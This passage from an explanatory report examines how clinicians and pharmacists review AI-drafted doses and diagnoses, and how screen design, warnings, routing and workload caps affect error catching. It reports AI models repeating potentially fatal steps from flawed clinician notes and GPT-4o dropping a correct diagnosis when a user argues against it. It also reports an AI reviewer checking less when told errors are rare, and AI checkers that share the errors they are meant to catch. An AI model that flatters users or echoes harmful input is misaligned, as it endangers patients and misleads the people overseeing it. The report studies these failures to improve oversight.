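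Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this copying on a larger scale. They tested 8 models, some at several reasoning settings (21 versions in all), on 61 difficult published cases. Each version worked on each case first without help, then with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. Some notes contained the right diagnosis and sensible next steps. In others, the researchers left out the right diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them harmful.

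The poor notes lowered the share of cases in which a model listed the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Good notes helped every model, although some of the improvement came from models repeating a diagnosis already in the notes.

The harmful next steps are more worrying for a medication review. Experts had graded some of these steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. A doctor who sees her own mistake reworded as the AI's analysis may take it as confirmation.

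Telling the model that the clinician was unsure, with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it, and kept the benefit of good notes. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. Withholding the clinician's first opinion is a simpler protection, because the model then can't copy it.

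It is therefore best for the person and the AI to answer separately, and for the screen to show both answers afterwards. In the invented pharmacy, the AI drafts the dose before the pharmacist sees the case, so it can't copy her, but it may have copied the doctor. If the ward notes say "start full-dose anticoagulant" and the AI reads them, its recommendation of a full dose isn't independent support for the doctor's choice. The screen should show the pharmacist whether the AI had those notes.

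A chat box on the review screen brings the problem back. Lopez and colleagues had models choose a diagnosis, then argued for a different one. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when they argued for it, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a right diagnosis only about 6% or 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. If a pharmacist asks a model like GPT-4o whether a dose is too high and it agrees, she has learned almost nothing about the dose and should check the kidney result instead.

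### What explanations add

Many designers hope that an explanation will help reviewers find the flaw in a bad suggestion. The doctors in the sepsis simulation saw four with every dose:

- how much better the AI rated this dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of dying
- the five measurements that had influenced it most
- the three past patients that had influenced it most

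In a 2024 eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues analyzed where 19 of those doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks went to the dose. The doctors looked at each explanation about 94 times when the dose was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a clear difference. The study had too few doctors to rule out a real increase, and doctors may look at an explanation without thinking about it.

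Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor any more after an unsafe suggestion than after a safe one. These doctors had less need to look, because they had just examined the patient and could compare the AI's dose with their own. Failing to look would be much more dangerous for a pharmacist who sees the AI's dose first, because she has no dose of her own to compare it with and may not have read the chart.

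The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of individual explanations had no relation to how much they looked at them.

An earlier and larger experiment tested whether an explanation changes what doctors prescribe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose fluid and blood-pressure drug doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements behind it.

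The AI's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml when it came with an explanation. The pattern was the same for the blood-pressure drug, so the explanation added no measurable influence. Some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The experiment measured only the AI's influence, so we can't use it to estimate how often doctors catch errors.

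Other doctors' doses shifted the fluid prescription by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. Comparing this with the effect of the AI's doses doesn't settle the earlier question of whether doctors defer more to machines than to colleagues, because the colleagues' doses and the AI's doses were different numbers.

Studies that used deliberately wrong suggestions also provide little evidence that explanations help. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier test of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from poor recommendations. In a non-medical experiment they also discuss, adding an explanation made people follow the AI more, and bad explanations had as much effect as good ones. Correct explanations didn't significantly help the medical students in Teng and colleagues' trial.

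Buçinca and colleagues offer the plausible reason that checking every explanation takes effort, so people treat the mere presence of one as a sign that the AI is competent. The reasons an LLM writes down also may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the dose is right.

The drug-impurity experts benefited, unlike these clinicians, because they could check each of the software's examples for the suspicious group of atoms. A few unfamiliar patients are harder to compare with the one being treated. In the sepsis simulation, doctors rated past patients the least useful of the four explanations, at only 1.4 out of 4.

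An explanation is most useful when it includes something the reviewer can check. For example, a pharmacist who reads "Dose based on a kidney result of 78 from 6:10 yesterday" can see that the result is old, whereas "Dose adjusted for kidney function" only reassures her.

### Warning lights and shared errors

A warning cue directs the reviewer's attention to particular suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint from the team behind the earlier trial of AI-trained doctors, tested such a cue. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

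Doctors in the trial's treatment group saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, intended to lower their expectations. They also saw a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

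The result is encouraging, although the interval is also consistent with a very small benefit. The score covers all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points, but the published abstract doesn't report them separately. The same doctors received both the accuracy statement and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a simple statement of the AI's own confidence made no detectable difference.

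According to the trial's registration, the light was red when the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was between that figure and 100%, and green at 100%. The three checking models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendations, so only two of the checks came from other models.

People inserted the errors in the trial, whereas in a hospital pharmacy GPT-5.1 would be checking its own mistakes. A model that misread a patient's record when drafting a dose may well misread it again when rating the dose, so the traffic light could perform worse on real errors than on planted ones.

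Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Two models make the same error and rate a dangerous dose at 95%, while a third avoids the error and rates it at 55%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange. Using the lowest rating would turn it red, but would also produce more red lights on sound doses. A later section covers how many warnings a reviewer can tolerate.

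Using different models protects patients only to the extent that the models miss different errors. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of dangerous suggestions. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same suggestion only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). With 5 dangerous suggestions a day, that happens about once every 25 days. But if one of the 5 each day depends on an overnight kidney result that none of the models received, all three will miss it every day, and adding a fourth model without that result wouldn't help.

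Lopez and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked one model the same question 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of its answers. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones. Voting in this way removes occasional mistakes but not systematic ones, which then look well supported. For GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps remained because the model repeated them consistently.

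A missing warning may also make the reviewer less careful. Suppose the pharmacist catches 80% of dangerous suggestions without any lights. With lights, she catches 95% of those marked red and 50% of the rest, because she relaxes when there is no red light. If the system marks a share *r* of dangerous suggestions red, her catch rate is:

**catch rate with lights = 95% × *r* + 50% × (1 − *r*)**

This exceeds 80% only if *r* is above two-thirds. These figures are invented, but the students in Lyell and colleagues' study became less vigilant in much this way when the software wrongly gave no warning.

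The best checker can't make the same mistake as the model it checks. For the anticoagulant, a simple rule that reads the newest kidney result directly from the laboratory system would catch the error, even though it is far less capable than an LLM. The screen should also show what was checked. "Dose checked against kidney result from 5:40 today" gives the pharmacist much more information than a green circle.

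### Putting the evidence beside the suggestion

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete review screen that Google researchers built for g-AMIE, an AI that takes patients' histories by text chat. g-AMIE may not give individual medical advice during the chat. Afterwards it drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. Nothing it drafts reaches the patient until a doctor approves it.

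Ten doctors helped design the screen. The patient's main complaint is at the top, and the full chat transcript is on the left. The note is in the middle, divided into the patient's account, measurements, the likely diagnosis and the plan. The draft message is on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

This layout lets the doctor compare a statement in the note with the patient's own words without opening another page. Separating the patient's report from the diagnosis makes it easier to see where the AI began to interpret. Asking for more information is also one of the two main choices, so a doctor in doubt isn't limited to approving or rejecting.

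The researchers tested the screen on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the drafts without knowing whether g-AMIE or a human clinician had produced them. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Each review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The doctors' edits to g-AMIE's notes rarely improved the diagnosis. Other physicians judged that the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. When early-career doctors had written the draft, the edits improved it in about 12. One reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already better than the early-career doctors', so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse.

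The independent physicians rated the reviewing doctor's final decision favorably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their usual complaint was that the doctor hadn't edited the note appropriately. This is a reason to doubt that a well-designed screen is enough. The researchers planted no dangerous errors, so these figures don't show how often reviewers would catch them.

Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the justification for the diagnosis. Long justifications add reading time, and these doctors evidently didn't think the next reader would need them.

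The example screen in Vedadi and colleagues' paper also shows the limits of giving reviewers source data. Its note didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. A reviewer couldn't have caught this omission by checking the note against the transcript, because nothing in the note contradicted what the patient had said. To help reviewers catch omissions, a screen needs to list what a complete plan for that problem should contain.

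All the reviewers had the transcript, so the study can't show how much it helped. A link to the full record lets a pharmacist check the suggestion, but a busy one may not open it, or may open it and overlook the line that matters. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students often missed the dangerous drug even after opening the right reference entry. The few values that decide the dose should therefore appear next to it, each with its date and time.

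### One dose on two screens

Suppose that the kidney function of the man on the surgical ward fell overnight from 78 to 24 milliliters a minute, and that his anticoagulant needs a lower dose below 30 (both figures are invented). Here is the AI's full dose for him on a bad screen and a better one:

| | Bad screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| First thing the pharmacist sees | "Recommended: 80 mg twice a day" | Diagnosis, weight, current drugs and kidney results, without the AI's dose |
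| Kidney function | "Adjusted for kidney function", with a link to the record | "78 at 6:10 yesterday, 24 at 5:40 today" |
| Her first action | Approve or reject | Choose full dose, reduced dose, none or "need more information" |
| The AI's reason | A paragraph about guidelines for blood clots | "80 mg twice a day, based on kidney result of 78 from yesterday" |
| Warning | "96% confident", in green | "The AI did not use the newest kidney result" |
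| Other steps the drug needs | Nothing shown | "Follow-up blood test: not ordered" |
| Ways to respond | One click to approve, a written reason and a phone call to reject | Approve, change, or send the doctor a prepared question, with similar effort for each |

On the bad screen, every line gives the pharmacist a reason to approve. The dose is normal for a man of his weight, and the explanation is true but incomplete. The 96% may be an accurate estimate of how often the AI is right, but it doesn't reflect last night's result. She can catch the error only if she opens the record unprompted.

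On the better screen, she reads "24" before she has seen any dose and chooses "reduced dose". The software then shows the AI's full dose and holds the order because the two conflict. If she misses the 24 and chooses "full dose", the warning about the old result gives her another chance to catch the error. The warning relies on a simple comparison of dates, so it works even if every LLM in the hospital received yesterday's figure. The line about the blood test guards against omissions.

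If the extra step takes 10 seconds and the pharmacy limits it to the 100 suggestions a day that involve high-risk drugs, it adds about 17 minutes to the reviewer's day. The other improvements take her almost no extra time per suggestion, though someone has to connect the screen to the laboratory system and keep the lists of required tests up to date.

For this error, the hospital could go further and stop the AI from drafting a dose when a newer kidney result exists. That would be safer than relying on anyone to notice, and it would free the pharmacist to focus on problems that no rule covers.

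The better screen still fails if the laboratory hasn't released the overnight result. The pharmacist would see only the 78, choose the full dose and find that the AI agrees with her. One more line on the screen can reduce that danger: "Blood sample taken at 5:40 today, result pending."

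## How many suggestions a reviewer can check

Doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking study spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each simulated patient. At that rate, reviewing the invented pharmacy's 500 daily suggestions would take 45 hours. At 30 seconds each, one pharmacist could finish in a little over 4 hours.

Pharmacists take about as long to check a patient's prescriptions as doctors take to examine a mannequin. *Pharmaceutical Analysis of Inpatient Prescriptions* reports that 16 hospital pharmacists needed an average of 5 minutes and 29 seconds per patient, ranging from 30 seconds to 15 minutes. They moved back and forth between the drug list and the record as one question led to another, then reread the list before approving it. Since that time covers everything prescribed for the patient, reviewing the 500 suggestions takes about 9 hours if they belong to 100 patients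 and the pharmacist reviews each patient's suggestions together.

Rejecting a suggestion takes much longer than reading one. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* estimates, from 60 patients with duplicate opioid orders, that a pharmacist spent 5 minutes when nothing needed changing and 21 minutes when a doctor or nurse had to be contacted. The fairly good pharmacist in the first section stops 24 suggestions a day. At 21 minutes each, rejecting them would take more than 8 hours, twice as long as reading all 500 suggestions at 30 seconds each. A pharmacist who has fallen behind can save 21 minutes by letting a doubtful order pass, but only a few seconds by skimming one.

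### When checking costs as much as doing the work

To check an AI-suggested dose fully, a pharmacist has to find the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, then work out what the dose should be, just as she would have done without the AI. A full check can therefore take as long as the task itself, so the AI saves time only if she checks less thoroughly or has a faster way to check.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific work. Reviewing a 200-line program can take more effort than writing it, because the reader must first reconstruct the author's reasoning.

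*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst saves more time but leaves both errors in the brief. When a hospital reports the hours its AI has saved, the total may include time saved by skipping checks.

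Lijo models checking with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects:

**catch rate = 1 − e^(−checking time ÷ average time needed to find an error)**

Suppose a pharmacist needs an average of 2 minutes to find an error when there is one. The formula then gives:

| Time per suggestion | Hours a day for 500 | Catch rate | Dangerous suggestions that get through each day |
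|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.2 | 22% | 3.9 |
| 2 minutes | 16.7 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 5.4 minutes | 45 | 93% | 0.3 |

To catch 80% of the errors, she would need 3.2 minutes per suggestion, or 27 hours a day. If putting the deciding laboratory value next to the dose cut the average search to 30 seconds, she could catch 80% in less than 7 hours, so changing the screen can help as much as hiring several more pharmacists.

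The 2-minute figure is invented, and the formula assumes that the reviewer would find every error if she looked for long enough. She won't if the record lacks the result or she doesn't know the drug.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades, and doctors override most of them. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 drug-interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* also reports override rates of up to 90% and links them to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. The problem is usually called alert fatigue, a decline in attention to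 warnings after many irrelevant ones.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. In Alanazi and colleagues' study, doctors most often said they were overriding an alert because they would monitor the patient as it recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as it recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share varies so much that a hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether its doctors are right to dismiss alerts, so someone has to read a sample of the overridden ones.

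Doctors pay more attention to warnings that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appeared only when a patient's genes slowed the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken one of these painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 4% for the rest. Many doctors apparently reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. This can be wrong, because a patient who takes a drug safely for a month can still bleed in the next.

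For allergies, a patient's earlier use of a drug is often better evidence. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines whether software could use records of earlier doses to recognize false allergy alerts, so that doctors wouldn't have to dismiss them by hand.

Fewer interruptions may also make the remaining ones more effective. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of drug interaction alerts. One ranked the alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other interrupted them for every alert. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second, so they overrode most of them at both. The staff and patients also differed, so the ranking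 may not explain the whole gap.

An AI that attaches a caution to every suggestion would recreate this problem for the pharmacist. Even if cautions appeared on only 100 of the 500 suggestions, and 4 of those 100 suggestions were dangerous, she would learn that she could dismiss 96% of cautions.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Most of the dangerous suggestions come with no warning, and the pharmacist has to find 5 among 500. This is harder because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

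In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working breast-screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all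 six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers. Rarity is therefore the likelier explanation, though the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

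The rarity of errors seems to affect how readily people object more than how well they detect errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items (*d′*, discussed in an earlier section) did not reliably change. The shift toward demanding more evidence was not reliably smaller among professionals than among novices. The average shift may be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

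The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. A pharmacist gets feedback mainly on the orders she rejects. Most of those were fine, so the feedback probably pushes her towards approving more.

A second reader may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in groups as in individuals. Combining several people's answers usually reduced misses. But in one experiment with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half the targets and the group did worse, because a majority vote strengthens a shared tendency to say "nothing here".

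All the studies in Caruso and colleagues' analysis involved searching images. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) provides some evidence from text, since people handling simulated email detected a smaller share of malicious messages when these were rarer. Medication review differs from both tasks because a pharmacist often has to work out the right dose before she can recognize a wrong one. None of these experiments varied how often a medication order was dangerous, so it is unknown how much rarity affects detection in a pharmacy.

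Rarity might not make reviewers more likely to miss an error. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback began to include borderline cases in a category as it became rarer. Similarly, a pharmacist who rarely sees a dangerous dose could start rejecting doses that are only unusual.

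### Why better models can make review harder

If the prevalence effect does apply to medication review, improving the model will strengthen the effect. Suppose a new model halves the pharmacy's rate of dangerous suggestions to 2.5 a day. The fairly good pharmacist responds by objecting less readily, rejecting 1% of sound suggestions instead of 4%. If her *d′* stays at 2.6, her catch rate falls from 80% to about 60%, and one dangerous suggestion still gets through each day. The new system looks like a success to her because she makes 15 fewer unnecessary calls a day.

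Lijo's model reaches a similar result for a reviewer with no psychological bias at all. She keeps checking as long as another minute is likely to save more than a minute of later work. As she searches without finding anything, the chance that an error remains falls, and she stops when it reaches a fixed level:

**chance of a remaining error at which to stop = average time to find an error ÷ extra cost of missing one**

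Both quantities on the right side of the formula are in minutes. The extra time is the time a missed error takes up later minus the time needed to correct it now. The model's error rate isn't in the formula, so with a better model, the reviewer reaches the stopping point sooner but leaves the same number of errors.

If a search takes 2 minutes and a missed error counts as 2,000 extra minutes of staff time, the reviewer stops when the chance of an error falls to 0.1%. At a base rate of 1%, she checks for 4.6 minutes and catches 90% of errors. At 0.5%, she checks for 3.2 minutes and catches 80%. In both cases, one error gets through every two days, so the better model saves staff time but doesn't make patients safer. For patients to benefit too, the hospital has to treat a serious bleed as worse than losing 33 hours of staff time, or make errors quicker to find.

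The exact result depends on the shape of the search formula and on the reviewer knowing the true error rate. If she believed that only 0.1% of suggestions were dangerous when the figure was 1%, by the same reasoning she would not check at all. Lijo tested such over-trust on an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When it was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond less strongly to a stated number than a model does.

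People also use better models for more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the pharmacy's success with 500 suggestions a day, 1% of them dangerous, led the hospital to send it 1,500 a day, 0.5% of them dangerous, the pharmacist would have to find 7.5 dangerous suggestions a day instead of 5, among three times as many suggestions.

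### Denying a claim in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, were signing claim denials in batches. A program called PXDX first picked out claims in which the test or procedure didn't match the diagnosis, according to the insurer's list. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

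At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 27,000 hours at 5.4 minutes each. At the faster rate, the pharmacist could approve her 500 suggestions in 10 minutes.

Cigna replied that the program simply matched codes for common, low-cost procedures, helped it pay doctors faster, and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, but a patient could still receive the bill.

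A doctor can't read a patient's record in the reported 1.2 seconds, so the doctors would have missed any good reason it contained for an unusual test. For errors of that kind, the review was rubber-stamping, even though a doctor signed each denial. The speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple matching program may be right most of the time. Nobody can calculate the doctors' catch rate, because nobody planted known errors among the claims.

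A US House committee asked Cigna for information about the program in May 2023, and patients sued the company in federal court in California that July. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed professional, not an AI tool alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. The law doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an insurer could assign a doctor to every decision but allow only seconds for each one.

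A hospital can at least leave bulk approval out of its review software. If a pharmacist can't approve 50 AI suggestions with one click, the hospital will find out sooner that she doesn't have time to review them.

### Routing the risky suggestions

Risk-based routing, a form of the escalation described in the first section, lets the pharmacist spend longer on fewer suggestions. Suppose she has 250 minutes, enough for 30 seconds on each of 500 suggestions or 2.5 minutes on each of 100. With the search formula and the 2-minute average used earlier, the results are:

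| How she spends 250 minutes | Dangerous suggestions caught each day | Get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 500 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 minutes on 100 that include 4 of the 5 dangerous ones | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 minutes on 100 that include 2 of the 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 minutes on 100 chosen at random | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Routing a fifth of the suggestions to the reviewer is better than having her skim all of them if that fifth contains more than about 31% of the dangerous ones. A fifth chosen using a list of high-risk drugs would probably contain well over that share. Routing also raises the proportion of dangerous suggestions in her queue, from 1% to 4% in the best case above, which should weaken any prevalence effect.

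Some systems use the model's own confidence to decide which suggestions a person reviews. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much AI output a regulated firm must review to keep errors below a set limit. When a tool didn't indicate its confidence, a person had to review everything, because the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. With citations and stated confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 test configurations. Choosing the confidence threshold after seeing the right answers made the workload look about 2.7 times smaller than it was, so a hospital should ask vendors when they chose theirs.

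Sending the right cases to a person doesn't guarantee that she will correct them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people considerably when it was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Most of these questions did need a person, so the routing had worked, but showing the model's answers undid much of the benefit. A routed suggestion is therefore a good candidate for decide-first review, in which the reviewer reaches her own judgment before seeing the model's.

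### Rules that block an order

A hard stop is a rule that blocks an order until someone changes the order or gets special permission. It takes no reviewer time unless it fires, and it works the same way on the five-hundredth order as on the first.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that stronger alerts stopped far more of the prescriptions they flagged. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.91%, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. Most problems with dose or frequency triggered a warning, so a large share of those prescriptions probably went ahead. The hospital set the alert level by type of problem, so some of the difference may reflect what the alerts were about. Still, only 517 of the 52,146 reminders led to an interception, so downgrading an alert to a reminder removes nearly all of its effect while still taking up reviewers'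 attention.

Hard stops can also harm patients. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole unless they took an extra step. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

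Some patients need more than the normal maximum dose. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder who kept losing potassium in the urine. The software raised a high-severity alert because the prescribed potassium exceeded the normal daily maximum, but the dose was right for that child. A hard stop would have delayed a necessary treatment.

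Hard stops therefore suit orders that almost no patient needs, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The hospital also needs a fast way to make exceptions, with a named specialist who can grant them at night.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an Amazon Pharmacy system that helps staff turn a doctor's instructions into the directions on a patient's label. A language model trained on 1,000 expert-annotated examples extracts details such as the dose and frequency. Fixed pharmacy rules and safety checks then assemble these details into a sentence, which limits the model's ability to produce directions that are plausible but wrong.

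A model trained on 1.5 million past directions led to 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions reviewed by experts, and general-purpose LLMs led to 4.38 times as many. In a trial in the working pharmacy, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%).

A near miss is an error that someone caught before it reached the patient. The number of near misses can fall because the system makes fewer errors or because staff catch fewer of them. The test on the 1,200 prescriptions supports the first explanation, since experts checked every one. But the lower count in the working pharmacy doesn't by itself rule out that staff had begun to trust the directions and look less closely.

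### Alerts only when something doesn't match

A program can also compare two things itself and interrupt the reviewer only when they disagree. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that checks whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images, 100 times with the AI's help and 100 times without. When the AI helped, half the pharmacists saw only whether the imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probability the AI assigned to each possible drug.

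Without AI, pharmacists caught 81.2% of the wrong pills. When the AI correctly flagged them, pharmacists caught 91.8% with the simple display and 96.1% with the chart. When the AI wrongly approved them, pharmacists caught 76.7% with the simple display and 83.3% with the chart.

That last comparison is very thin evidence that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice, although it has attracted attention for this. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong pills that the AI had approved, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 catches out of 30. The evidence that a correct objection from the AI helps is much more convincing because it rests on 22 bottles per pharmacist, although the pharmacists saw different images with and without AI.

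When the AI raised a false alarm by objecting to the right pills, pharmacists accepted 81.2% of them with the simple display and 86.2% with the chart, compared with 94.6% without AI. They also took longest on these decisions, at 9.3 seconds with the simple display and 7.6 seconds with the chart. The simple display saved no time overall, and the chart saved a little except when the AI raised a false alarm.

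The pharmacists saw far more errors than they would at work. The researchers filled 24% of the bottles wrongly and lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79% so that it would make enough mistakes to study. Lester and colleagues cite a real dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, if the AI were about 98.5% accurate on right and wrong pills alike, roughly half of its objections would be false. That is a far better ratio than for the interaction alerts, and a pharmacist can check each objection in seconds because both images are in front of her.

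The method works less well for doses, because there is no reference image of the right dose. It suits the parts of an order that can be checked against an existing record, such as a weight, an allergy or yesterday's dose of the same drug. Staff may also relax when no alert appears, as with the warning lights described earlier.

### Limiting the queue

A cap limits how many suggestions one person reviews in a shift. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* reports a hospital study in which pharmacists made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. Part of this increase would occur even if pharmacists stayed equally careful, because more orders give more chances for error. But errors more than triple from the first band to the second, while the number of orders roughly doubles.

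The article's overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders doesn't match its rate for shifts of at most 200 orders. That rate, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts, equals at least about 13 errors per 100,000 orders, so the two must have been calculated on different bases. Both rates include only errors that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many orders a pharmacist can check in a shift before the catch rate starts to drop.

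A hospital can instead set a cap from its own timings. If a check takes 2 minutes and the pharmacist stops 4.8% of suggestions, which take 21 minutes each, the average suggestion takes about 3 minutes. One pharmacist could then check about 140 suggestions in a seven-hour shift, and checking all 500 would take between three and four pharmacists.

The cap also needs a rule for suggestions beyond the 140th. If the software releases them automatically, more suggestions go unchecked on the busiest days. Holding them for review delays patients' treatment, so the hospital has to be able to call in another pharmacist or pause the AI's less urgent suggestions.

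### When the model is confidently wrong

Using the model's confidence to choose which suggestions to review fails to catch errors made with high confidence, such as the full dose it calculated from yesterday's kidney result for the man with the blood clot.

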